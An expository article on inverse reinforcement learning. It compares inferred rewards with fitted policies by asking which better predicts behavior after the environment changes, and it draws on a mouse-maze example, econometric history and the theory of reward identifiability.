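# Testing inferred rewards against fitted policies by predicting behavior in changed environments

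## Rewards, policies and what it means to change the environment

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from behavior. A reward function assigns a numerical score to states of the world or to actions, and IRL assumes that the observed person, animal or machine acts to get roughly the highest total score it can. Economists began studying the same problem in the 1980s, more than a decade before computer scientists did. They call it dynamic discrete choice, and they call the reward function a utility function. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that the two fields arrived at nearly the same equations.

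An observer can also record what the individual does in each situation and fit a rule that reproduces the record, without inferring a reward. The rule and the inferred reward may match the record equally well. One proposed way to choose between them is to change the individual's surroundings and see which predicts what it does next.

That proposal bears on two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether people predict each other by attributing rewards. In cognitive science, inverse planning is the hypothesis that people work out others' goals by running a model of rational planning backwards. The second question is whether the observed individual's behavior follows a reward. Someone may attribute a goal to a wind-up toy and predict its behavior quite well for a while, even though the toy has no goal.

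### A mouse at a junction

Suppose a mouse stands at a junction with two doors. The left door leads to a room with food, and the right door leads to an empty room. A state is a situation the mouse can be in, such as standing at the junction or sitting in the empty room. An action is something the mouse can do in a state, such as pushing the left door. The transition dynamics are the probabilities that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. Pushing the left door always takes the mouse to the left room if the door swings freely, but sometimes leaves it at the junction if the door sometimes jams. The environment consists of the states, the available actions and the transition dynamics.

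A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The mouse's policy, for example, might be to go left at the junction on nearly every visit. Its reward function might give the food a high score and everything else zero. A discount factor sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Both literatures combine these in a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

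A reward function predicts nothing by itself. Food may score as high as one likes, and it still takes a further step to get from that score to the left door. The planner is the assumed procedure that makes this step: it turns a reward function and an environment into behavior. The simplest planner always picks the action with the highest expected total. Real mice are less regular, and most current work uses a softmax planner, which favors better actions without ruling out worse ones:

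$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\sigma\big)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the mouse can expect if it takes $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterward. The sum in the denominator runs over all actions available in $s$. The parameter $\sigma$ sets the noise in the mouse's choices. As $\sigma$ shrinks toward zero, the probability that the mouse takes the better door approaches one, and as $\sigma$ grows, the mouse becomes equally likely to take either door. The transition dynamics affect the policy through $Q$, because a door's value depends on where it leads.

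Rawat and Rust point out that economists and IRL researchers explain the randomness differently. Economists assume that the mouse always takes the door it likes best at that moment, and that the observer cannot see its passing likes and dislikes. In IRL, the mouse itself randomizes its choices, but the resulting probabilities are the same.

### Fitting a policy and inferring a reward

A fitted policy is one that the observer estimates directly from recorded states and actions. Roboticists call this method behavioral cloning. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the observer collects demonstrations, chooses a family of rules (such as linear models or neural networks), chooses a measure of mismatch between the rule's actions and the recorded ones, and adjusts the rule to minimize the mismatch. For the mouse, this means calculating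 the share of past visits on which it went left. The method does not assume that the mouse wants anything or chooses well. Its best-known weakness is covariate shift, in which small errors add up as the policy runs and lead the learner into states that the demonstrations hardly covered.

IRL starts from a guess at the reward, runs the planner in the known environment, compares the resulting behavior with the recorded behavior, adjusts the reward and repeats. If the model mouse enters the food room less often than the real one, the algorithm raises the reward for food. When the planner is softmax and the reward is a weighted sum of features, Rawat and Rust show that this process converges when the model and the real individual collect the same expected amount of each feature, and that the resulting reward is also the maximum-likelihood fit to the observed choices.

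*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot in general infer both an individual's reward and its planner (the way it acts on that reward) from behavior alone. The observer must assume a planner or learn one from other data. For example, a mouse that goes left might like food and choose well, or it might like empty rooms and reliably pick the worse door. The second explanation is absurd, but ruling it out requires an assumption about mice.

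### Ng and Russell's claim

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave IRL its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They meant it for teaching machines skilled behavior by demonstration and for finding out which reward a natural system optimizes. They chose to infer a reward rather than simply copy the behavior because they considered the reward, not the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits the idea to Russell, who had introduced the problem in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998).

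Rewards tend to be more succinct than policies. In a bigger maze, a policy needs an entry for every junction, while the reward may need only a high score for food, and the planner works out the turns. But a reward function can still be large. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences for Google Maps whose reward function has 360 million parameters.

Arora and Doshi argue in their survey that a reward transfers to a changed environment more easily than a policy does. Even a slight change, such as more noise in the transitions, probably makes a learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward is unaffected, and the planner can work out new behavior from it. If the environment gains new states, the observer may only have to extend the reward to cover them. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city from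 an expert's routes. A robot that has copied the expert's turns has no basis for choosing one at an intersection the expert never visited, but a robot that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can still choose a sensible route.

These arguments concern the reward that the individual actually has, but IRL recovers only one of the many rewards that fit the observed behavior. Ng and Russell themselves named this degeneracy as a key issue in their paper. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that, because more than one reward can produce the same optimal policy, we cannot assume that a learned reward will yield the right behavior under new transition dynamics. In the most recent statement of the contrast, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin,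 Freihaut and colleagues write that a cloned policy stays tied to its training dynamics, and accordingly claim only that a reward can transfer "in principle".

### The steps of the test

Whether a particular inferred reward transfers is something an experimenter can check. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fit a policy and infer a reward from the same behavior in one environment.
2. Freeze both, along with the planner. No refitting after this point.
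3. Change the environment.
4. Predict. The fitted policy yields its action probabilities for the new situation as they stand; for the reward, run the planner again with the new transition dynamics.
5. Compare both predictions with what the individual does.

The experimenter might move the food to the right-hand room. The fitted policy still predicts that the mouse will go left, while a reward for food, combined with the planner, predicts that it will go right. But a reward for being in the left-hand room, whatever is in it, fits the original record equally well and also predicts left. The experiment therefore tests a specific reward combined with a specific planner, and one failed prediction does not show that the mouse has no reward.

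Step 4 gives the reward model the new transition dynamics, which the policy does not use. The mouse needs that information too. If it has not yet discovered that the food has moved, it will go left the first time, whatever it wants. Economists use the term "rational expectations" for the assumption that an individual's beliefs match the real dynamics, and Rawat and Rust regard it as a strong assumption. An experimenter can let the mouse explore the altered maze before the test, as long as nobody uses those visits to refit the models.

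The test result also depends heavily on how the observer describes the states. When the food moves, a policy that maps "junction" to "left" predicts the wrong behavior, but one that maps "smell of food behind a door" to "that door" predicts correctly, even though it contains no reward. Rawat and Rust similarly concede that economic models that only summarize behavior can predict the effects of some changes, provided the past record contains enough variation of the relevant kind. A fair test must therefore give the fitted policy access to the same cues as the inferred reward.

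The comparison in step 5 takes different forms. Engineers often work with a simulated expert whose true reward they know, so they can measure how much of that reward a machine loses by acting on the inferred one. Villin and colleagues use the worst such loss across a set of environments. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, check that their learned rewards can train successful behavior in versions of a task that were not used to learn them. Experimenters don't know the true reward of a mouse or a person, so they must compare actions instead, for instance by the share of choices that each model predicts correctly. Arora and Doshi warn that this percentage can mislead, because a wrong action in a single state may ruin the whole task.

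Some studies stop before step 5. Rawat and Rust describe a model of the Danish car market by Gillingham and colleagues, who fitted it under the country's very high tax on new cars and then used it to predict what people would do under other tax rates. These cross-environment predictions can be tested only if Denmark changes the tax.

When a human watcher predicts what the mouse will do, we can use the same maze to answer either of the two questions set out at the start. If a watcher has seen the food move and expects the mouse to go right, that expectation is evidence of how people predict. Only the mouse's choice is evidence about the mouse. A well-trained mouse may go left out of habit even when every watcher expects it to go right.

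### Why a held-out test is weaker

The usual way to check a statistical model is a held-out test, in which the model is fitted to part of the data and used to predict the rest. Ziebart and colleagues did this in 2008 with taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and according to Rawat and Rust, their inferred reward correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the held-out paths. Such a test detects a model that has merely memorized its data, but it does not show whether the model can predict what the drivers would do if the city closed a bridge.

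More data does not remove this limitation. A held-out test evaluates a reward only through the policy that the planner derives from it, so two rewards that yield the same policy, and a fitted policy with the same probabilities, all get the same score however many more runs the observer records. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the individual takes it. This reward reproduces the observed behavior perfectly, but it only restates the policy. Another hundred runs through the mouse's maze, with the food in its usual place, would not reveal that.

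*Quantifying Differences In Reward Functions* (2020) raises the same objection to the common practice of judging a learned reward by the behavior it produces in one evaluation environment, since the reward may encourage very different behavior in a slightly different one. The paper adds that the fault for a bad result may lie with either the reward or the procedure that was supposed to maximize it. Testing across environments removes the first problem, but the cause of a bad result remains ambiguous.

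### Kinds of change

The mildest change is a new starting point. The mouse might start in the empty room with the door open, while the rooms, the doors and the worth of food stay the same. This tests how much the record covers, because a policy fitted only at the junction has no entry for a mouse that starts elsewhere. In theory, an inferred reward handles the change easily. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that if the reward yields the right policies in the original environment, the guarantee extends to every starting point. With a short record, though, the scores it assigns to rooms the mouse never entered are still guesses.

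Changes to obstacles and doors make prediction harder because they alter the transition dynamics. If the left door is blocked and a longer route to the food is opened, the fitted policy predicts that the mouse will push at the blocked door. The reward model has to plan a new route, so its prediction also depends on how well the assumed planner matches the animal, which may want the food but fail to find the detour. Replanning also exposes any error in the reward that the old environment concealed. One source of such errors is potential shaping, a change to a reward function that leaves optimal behavior the same in one environment but can alter it in another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumed planners, a reward learned under one set of dynamics is not guaranteed to give the right optimal behavior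 under another, even when the two sets are nearly alike. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that performs well in the city but fails in the countryside because its designers did not separate drivers' preferences from the dynamics of city traffic.

A change in the value of an outcome instead makes the frozen reward itself out of date. If the mouse has eaten until it is full, every door still leads where it did, but the food is worth less. The frozen reward still predicts left, just as the fitted policy does. The reward model can get this case right only if its scores depend on something the experimenter can look up after the change, such as how long ago the mouse ate. Prices meet this condition. A tax enters a car buyer's utility in a known way, so the Danish model could handle a new tax rate without new data on tastes.

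Changing the set of options tests the planner. Under the softmax formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on their own $Q$ values, so adding a third door should leave the ratio between the first two unchanged. Suppose the first two doors lead to food and to an empty room, and the third leads to a second room with the same food. The formula then implies that a mouse which nearly always chose food will visit the empty room about half as often as before, because two doors now lead to food. That is implausible if the mouse first decides whether to eat and then picks a door. A fitted policy does no better unless it describes doors by features that the new door shares, because it otherwise has no probability for an action that never occurred in the record.

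The individual's own body can change too. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes changes in the agent's dynamics from changes in its surroundings and holds the goal fixed in both. Rawat and Rust describe a simulation by Fu and colleagues in which a four-legged "ant" lost the use of two legs. A policy trained by imitation failed completely, while a reward learned from the same kind of demonstrations let the ant learn to crawl. Formally, an injury is a change in the transition dynamics, since the same movement now has a different result. In a living animal it probably changes the reward as well, because walking on a hurt leg is painful. If a lame mouse stays at the junction, we cannot tell from that choice alone whether it has stopped caring about the food or finds the walk too painful.

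## The argument for requiring prediction in changed environments, and the objections to it

The argument for requiring a cross-environment test, in which frozen models must predict behavior after a change, has four steps.

1. An observer can redescribe any policy as the maximization of some reward.
2. A good fit in one environment therefore cannot support the reward over a policy that fits equally well.
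3. The reward adds something to the policy only where it implies that behavior will change, and how.
4. An observer who claims to have found the reward must therefore test it in an environment where it implies such a change.

The argument starts with an easy theorem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) constructs a reward function from a policy by assigning 1 to the action the individual takes in each state and 0 to every other action. A planner that maximizes only the next reward then reproduces the policy exactly. This method works for a wind-up toy as well as for a mouse.

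When the transition dynamics change, rewards made this way predict the same behavior as the old policy. Going left at the junction still scores 1 after the food has moved, so the planner still picks left. The logarithmic reward that Rawat and Rust describe gives the same result even with a planner that looks ahead. In their softmax model, every state has a value of zero under this reward, whatever the transition dynamics, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one. Since all destinations are worth the same, changing where actions lead does not change the policy the planner returns. A reward for food, by contrast, predicts different behavior once the food moves.

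### The argument in economics

Economists worked out much of this argument between the 1940s and the 1970s, because they wanted to predict the effects of laws and taxes that no government had yet tried. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo imagined someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road and records its top speed for each position of the gas pedal. The record may be very accurate, and it is enough for driving at a chosen speed. But it doesn't show how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation between pedal and speed has little autonomy, a term he took from his colleague Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal of autonomy, because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens in the others.

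Haavelmo defined a relation's autonomy by considering all the structures that an economy might realistically have. A relation is more autonomous if it holds in more of them. A relation that combines several others is usually less autonomous than each of them, and never more. A fitted policy is such a combination, because it depends on what the mouse wants, what it believes and where the doors lead, and a change in any of the three can make it fail.

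Haavelmo also explained why the fitted policy predicts so well before the environment changes. A factor may have a large potential influence on behavior but no factual influence in a particular record, because it never varied there. If the food was always on the left, the observer can leave its location out of the fitted policy without losing accuracy on that record.

He did not think logic alone could identify the autonomous relations, because any relation might follow from a still more basic one. Finding the stable ones was "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art". Calling a function a reward does not make it stable, so the same caution applies to rewards.

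Haavelmo returned to the point in a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, suggesting that the value of a parameter, rather than the expected value of $y$ for a given $x$, may link the past to a new economic regime. A respondent in the same proceedings found this unclear and asked what the right-hand side of an equation such as $y = \beta x$ could give except the expected value of $y$ for a given $x$. In a one-line equation there is indeed no difference. But the expected action in a given state is a policy, and a reward is a parameter that affects the action only through the transition dynamics. If a new regime changes the dynamics, the expected action can change even though the reward stays the same.

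Jacob Marschak's *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953) explains when the deeper parameters are necessary, using the example of a monopolist choosing how much of a taxed product to make. If the tax stays the same, the firm needs only past records of output and profit. If the tax has often varied, the firm can include it in the fitted relation. The firm needs to know its demand curve and its costs separately only when the tax changes in a way that the records don't cover.

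Robert Lucas used the argument against the large forecasting models of the 1970s, and credited Marschak, among others, with anticipating him. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), he granted that these models forecast well in the short run, but argued that this was no evidence about what would happen under a new government rule, because people change their own decision rules when the government changes its rules.

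His simplest example is a consumer who spends a fixed fraction $k$ of "permanent income", the steady income that would be worth as much as the income the consumer expects. The consumer estimates it from past income. An economist who knows nothing of this reasoning can still find, by trial and error, an equation that fits the consumer's spending well:

$$c_t = k(1-\beta)\,y_t + k\beta(1-\lambda)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\lambda^j y_{t-j} + u_t$$

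Here $c_t$ is spending and $y_t$ is income in period $t$, $\beta$ is the discount factor, $\lambda$ sets how slowly older incomes lose weight, and $u_t$ is random. The equation is in effect a fitted policy. Suppose the government announces a permanent supplement of $x$ per period. A consumer who understands the announcement immediately raises spending by $kx$. The equation predicts an initial rise of only $kx(1-\beta\lambda)$, which is 43 percent of the true effect if $\beta$ is 0.95 and $\lambda$ is 0.6. The prediction then rises gradually to the correct figure. If the supplement grows at a constant rate instead, the prediction may stay wrong forever.

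Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had calculated the effect of a tax credit on firms' investment by treating the credit as permanent. If firms know that credits are frequent but always temporary, they hurry to invest while they can. In that case, Lucas found that the effect on how much capital firms want was about seven times as large as when the credit is treated as permanent. For a credit that lasts a year on average and then disappears for five, the effect was about 4.5 times as large.

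These theoretical calculations show that a fitted rule would fail if people reasoned in a certain way, but they do not compare the rule's predictions with those of a utility model after an actual change. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, judged the record of attempts to estimate preferences that stay fixed when government policy changes "at best, mixed", with few stable parameters found in economic data. Economics therefore gives a good reason to test utilities in changed environments, and some reason to expect that many will fail.

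### The argument in philosophy

The philosopher James Woodward built a general account of explanation on a similar idea in *Making Things Happen* (2003). For Woodward, an intervention changes one factor and can affect the outcome only through that factor. A generalization explains an outcome if it would still hold under at least some interventions, so that we can use it to work out what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward calls this invariance and treats it as a matter of degree.

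By Woodward's standard, a fitted policy does explain something. If we lift the mouse out of the food room and put it back at the junction, it goes left, as the policy predicts, but the policy's prediction fails if we move the food. A correct food reward predicts the mouse's behavior under both interventions, so it explains more. Woodward's account supports testing rewards in changed environments, but it does not imply that a model explains nothing if it fails those tests.

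Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) is about predicting something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Xu and Rivera summarize his view as, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and we can only ask how well we can model it as one. Dennett insisted that the patterns we pick out this way are real, and that an observer who ignored them would miss something. But on his view, if a food reward reliably predicts what the mouse does in many altered mazes, there is no further fact about whether the mouse really wants food.

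In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend mentalism against behaviorism. Behaviorists, in their terms, hold that preferences and beliefs are only constructs for redescribing behavior. Mentalists hold that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena that we cannot observe directly, like electrons. A behaviorist need not worry that every policy has some reward that fits it, because a behaviorist expects a reward only to redescribe behavior. A mentalist wants evidence that the reward corresponds to something real. Successful prediction in changed environments is one kind of evidence, though a mentalist can also use psychological evidence other than choices.

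### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose using the idea behind the test to define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the perfect shape to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

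In one example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares covered with ice. The mouse chooses left or right, moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore gives the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter reverses the odds for the cheese and the mouse learns of it, the mouse should switch to left. It should also switch if the odds for the cheese stay the same but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slips the opposite way from its choice.

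Further interventions separate the mouse's goal from its means of reaching that goal. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, and the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such interventions to label each variable as a decision, a goal or neither, and they prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions.

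One of those assumptions is that agents always choose the best available action, so the proof assumes the planner that an experimenter would want to check. The labels also depend on which variables the observer includes. If the observer records the mouse's position but not the cheese, the algorithm infers that the mouse wants to be in a certain square.

It may seem odd that, under this definition, a thermostat by itself is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues do not generally count a policy as an agent once its training has ended, although they do count the training process. If behavior does not adapt within a single experimental session,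 evolution or a trainer may still have fitted it to its purpose long before.

### Can a compact summary explain without transferring?

Suppose a mouse passes fifty junctions with two exits each and turns toward the food every time. "It wants food" summarizes all fifty turns, and they seem to be evidence for that claim even if no one tests the mouse in a rebuilt maze. The theorem guarantees that some reward fits any policy, but not that the reward can be described briefly. A mouse that turned at random would turn toward the food at all fifty junctions about once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts.

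Xu and Rivera base a measure of goal-directedness on this idea. They compare the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward at random and solving for a nearly optimal policy with the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. In simulated environments with ten states and four actions, they trained a classifier to tell optimized policies from random ones. The most useful feature was whether the policy chose actions that left the agent where it was. This feature helps show whether a policy was optimized, but it gives little indication of what the policy is for.

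The objection does require weakening the argument's second step. A match between behavior and a short reward is evidence, but mainly against chance, and the more serious alternative explanation is a fitted policy. A trainer could have drilled the mouse at each junction separately, and its turns would match the food reward just as well. Orseau and colleagues propose counting a system as an agent if an objective function compresses its behavior. Kenton and colleagues object that a single choice between two actions is already too short to compress, and that the method would count the rock in the pipe as an agent because it considers only what a system actually does.

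Simplicity doesn't select the right reward either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reward and its planner by the length of the shortest program that outputs both. They argue that one of the simplest pairs combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs the observed policy. The pair we would consider reasonable needs a longer program, because it has to describe the individual's biases as well as its goals. So the fifty turns are good evidence that something directed the mouse to the food, but they don't show whether the mouse would find the food again if we moved it.

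### Can a policy take the environment as an input?

External conditions and a person's preferences together determine the best decision. Haavelmo himself wrote that if each set of conditions has exactly one best decision, economists may "jump over" the preferences and relate decisions directly to conditions. An observer of the mouse can do the same by replacing the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ with $\pi(a \mid s, M)$, where $M$ describes where the doors lead and what lies behind them. This policy can send the mouse right when the food is on the right, and it contains no reward.

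This is a sound objection to any claim that only rewards transfer, since flexible models of this kind do sometimes predict people's choices in new settings. But to learn how behavior depends on $M$, the observer needs a record in which $M$ varied, as Marschak's firm needed past changes in the tax. If the food has always been on the left, any response to food on the right fits the record. A reward model can make a prediction from a single maze because the planner supplies the dependence on $M$. The weakness of this approach is that the observer has assumed this dependence without ever seeing it.

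A policy that responds well to many different environments must carry a lot of information about how they work. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives a procedure for extracting this information. The procedure mixes two interventions in varying proportions and finds the proportion at which the policy's decision changes. The experimenter can use these proportions to calculate the probabilities that connect the variables in the environment. The procedure requires the utility function as an input, so it recovers what the policy implies about the world but not what the agent wants.

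The dispute would disappear if $\pi(a \mid s, M)$ gave the same predictions as the food reward for every possible environment $M$. No behavioral test could then separate the two, and the reward would be a shorter way of writing the same policy.

### What if preferences depend on context?

One objection is that a real preference may hold only in some contexts. A woman may prefer tea at home and coffee at work. An observer who infers from her breakfasts that she likes tea will wrongly predict what she drinks at the office. Kenton and colleagues note in passing that people may be almost perfect agents in some contexts and as easy to manipulate as tools in others. If so, requiring a reward to hold everywhere would rule out most of what we ordinarily call wanting something.

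The observer can answer by including the context in the reward. A reward that is high for tea at home and for coffee at work makes definite predictions about a new home and a new office. Dietrich and List have similarly modeled preferences as depending on which properties of the options and the context matter to the person. But the observer has to specify the context before seeing the result. Fitting a new reward in each place can accommodate any behavior, so it only redescribes the behavior, as in the first step.

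Haavelmo's notion of autonomy also allows for rewards that hold only in some environments. If a person's liking for coffee carries over from one office to another but not to weekends, it is more autonomous than a record of what they did one morning and less autonomous than a general taste for coffee. Tests should measure how widely a reward applies, and one failed prediction may only show a limit of that range.

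### What if the planner or the beliefs are wrong?

The reward model predicts behavior by combining a reward with a planner and beliefs about the environment, so a prediction can fail even if the reward is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behavior alone does little to identify which part is wrong, because for any reward and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

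Successful predictions also leave the reward uncertain. A mouse that likes food and reliably picks the door it prefers behaves exactly like one that hates food and reliably picks the door it likes less, and changing the maze does not distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observing an individual in more environments does not necessarily reveal its reward.

The choice between these two descriptions makes no difference for predicting the mouse's behavior, but it matters a great deal for giving the mouse what it likes.

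Less extreme errors are easier to deal with, because an experimenter can often determine one part, such as the reward or the beliefs, separately. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, who almost certainly want to win the game when they serve. Taking that reward as given, the researchers could infer from the directions of the serves what the servers believed about their chances. An experimenter who wants to infer a reward can do the reverse and first establish what the individual believes. With people, the easiest way is often to ask them what they believe or tell them the relevant facts.

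The timing of the change also matters. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that come before an agent settles on its policy, so that it can take them into account, from changes that come afterward without its knowledge. Only the first kind tests the reward fairly. Lucas similarly conceded that his own theory would be hard to apply when governments deliberately fool consumers, though he saw no reason to expect the fitted equation to do better.

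The planner needs to be constrained in a similar way. For example, an experimenter might estimate from other tasks how many turns ahead a mouse can plan, and then keep that estimate fixed. If a prediction fails, the experimenter can reasonably revise the planner to form a new hypothesis, but the revised model needs to be tested in a new environment.

### What a pass and a failure license

Suppose the experimenter moves the food to the right-hand room, lets the mouse explore, and then sees it go right. The observer may reject the fitted policy that predicted left and any reward that made the same prediction, such as a reward for being in the left-hand room. The observer may also rely on the food reward to predict behavior after similar changes, such as moving the food again. It is less clear that the food reward will predict behavior when a door is blocked, which requires different planning,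 or when the mouse has just eaten. The test also doesn't rule out a policy of following the smell of food, which would have predicted right too.

The inferred reward's correct prediction is evidence for it over the fitted policy only because the fitted policy predicted wrongly. If the experimenter had repainted the walls and left the food where it was, both models would have predicted that the mouse would go left, and seeing it do so would not have helped the observer choose between them.

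If the mouse keeps going left after the food has moved, the fitted policy has predicted its behavior better than the inferred reward has. The observer can then justifiably stop using this reward with this planner for this kind of change. Before concluding that the mouse does not want the food, the observer must rule out that the mouse failed to notice the move or is acting out of habit. Concluding that no reward describes the mouse would take much more evidence, such as a series of changes that the mouse clearly knows about and never responds to.

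The mouse might also do something that neither model predicted, such as trying the two rooms in turn. It would still have adapted to the change, which is what Kenton and colleagues look for in an agent, so the observer should try to find a better reward or planner before giving up on rewards as an explanation.

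## What theory proves about when an inferred reward transfers

Infinitely many rewards fit any record of behavior from a single environment. When the planner is softmax, mathematicians can describe this set of rewards exactly and work out which changes to the environment would distinguish the rewards in it. In nearly all of their results, they assume that the individual has the same reward in every environment, knows the transition dynamics, and plans the way the observer supposes.

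### The reward that restates the policy

The value $V(s)$ of a state is the total discounted reward that the individual can expect from there on, including what it gains from being free to choose. In the softmax model, values satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} \exp\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, $\beta$ is the discount factor and $\sigma$, the temperature, is the noise in the individual's choices. If $\beta$ is below one, the equation has exactly one solution. The numerator inside the exponential is $Q(s,a)$, so the softmax formula becomes $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\sigma\big)$.

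Now return to the logarithmic (or log-policy) reward, $\hat r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$, for any fitted policy that gives every action some probability. To find the values, try zero for every state. The right-hand side of the equation becomes

$$\sigma \log \sum_a \exp\big(\log \pi(a \mid s)\big) = \sigma \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \sigma \log 1 = 0.$$

Zero therefore solves the equation, and since there is only one solution, every state has a value of zero. So $Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a)$, and the softmax formula returns the policy we started with. The transition probabilities only multiply $V(s')$, which is zero, so replacing them with any others doesn't change the calculation.

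The values are zero even though every $\hat r(s,a)$ is negative, because the individual also gains from being able to choose among actions. In IRL this gain is a bonus for randomizing, and in the economists' version it comes from taking whichever action the individual likes best at the moment. Under this reward, the gain in each state exactly offsets the average negative reward from the actions.

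Conversely, any reward that predicts the same behavior in every environment must equal $\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$ plus a constant. When all the actions in a state lead to the same place, behavior depends only on the immediate rewards, so these must equal $\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$ plus an amount that depends only on the state. That amount must be the same in every state. Otherwise some states would be worth more than others, and the individual would change its behavior when an action began to lead somewhere better. Apart from the added constant, a fitted policy is equivalent to exactly one reward hypothesis, under which behavior never adapts to new transition dynamics, so testing a reward against a fitted policy in changed environments also tests one reward against another.

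### Potential shaping

Rawat and Rust give a formula for the other rewards that fit the same policy. Choose any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and let

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s' \mid s,a) - h(s).$$

This is potential shaping. It subtracts $h(s)$ from the reward when the individual leaves a state and adds the expected, discounted $h(s')$ of the next state. Along any path, each addition cancels with the next subtraction, so the new values are $V(s) - h(s)$ and each $Q(s,a)$ falls by $h(s)$. Since this amount is the same for every action in a state, the choice probabilities do not change.

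When $h$ equals the true value function $V$, the formula gives $Q(s,a) - V(s) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is the log-policy reward. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward differs from the true reward by exactly the shaping term for $h = V$.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch, 2021) studies the size of the whole set of rewards that produce a given policy. Its first theorem shows that for any choice of value for each state, exactly one reward produces both the policy and those values. This version of the theorem comes from the restatement in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022). An observer who knows the policy perfectly can therefore still choose every state's value freely, which means a hundred free numbers in an environment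 with a hundred states. Setting them all to zero gives the log-policy reward.

The formula for $r_h$ contains the old transition probabilities $p$. If the observer stores $r_h$ as a fixed table of action scores and then changes the dynamics, the $h$ terms no longer cancel, because the table averages $\beta h(s')$ over the old probabilities. As a result, $r_h$ and $r$ can predict different behavior. If the observer instead scored each transition separately, adding $\beta h(s')$ only for the state the individual actually reached, the terms would cancel under any dynamics with the same discount factor. However, much of IRL scores actions, so the rewards it infers depend on the old dynamics.

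### The two-door maze in numbers

Suppose the room with food is worth 2 to the mouse and the empty room 0. The temperature is 1, there is no discounting, and each trial ends when the mouse enters a room. The food is behind the left door, so the mouse goes left with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) = 7.39/8.39 = 0.88$.

The log-policy reward is $\log 0.88 = -0.13$ for the left door, $\log 0.12 = -2.13$ for the right door, and zero for both rooms. Potential shaping gives the same rewards. The junction's value is $\log(e^2 + 1) = 2.13$, so the shaped reward is $2 - 2.13$ for going left and $0 - 2.13$ for going right. The door rewards differ by 2, as the original room rewards do, so both reward functions predict left with probability 0.88.

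If we swap what lies behind the doors, the mouse should go left with probability 0.12 under the room reward, but still with probability 0.88 under the log-policy reward. Each time the mouse goes right, the likelihood ratio in favor of the room reward grows by a factor of $0.88/0.12$, or about 7.4, and each time it goes left, the ratio shrinks by the same factor. If the mouse goes right on nine of ten trials, the ratio is $e^{16}$, or almost nine million to one.

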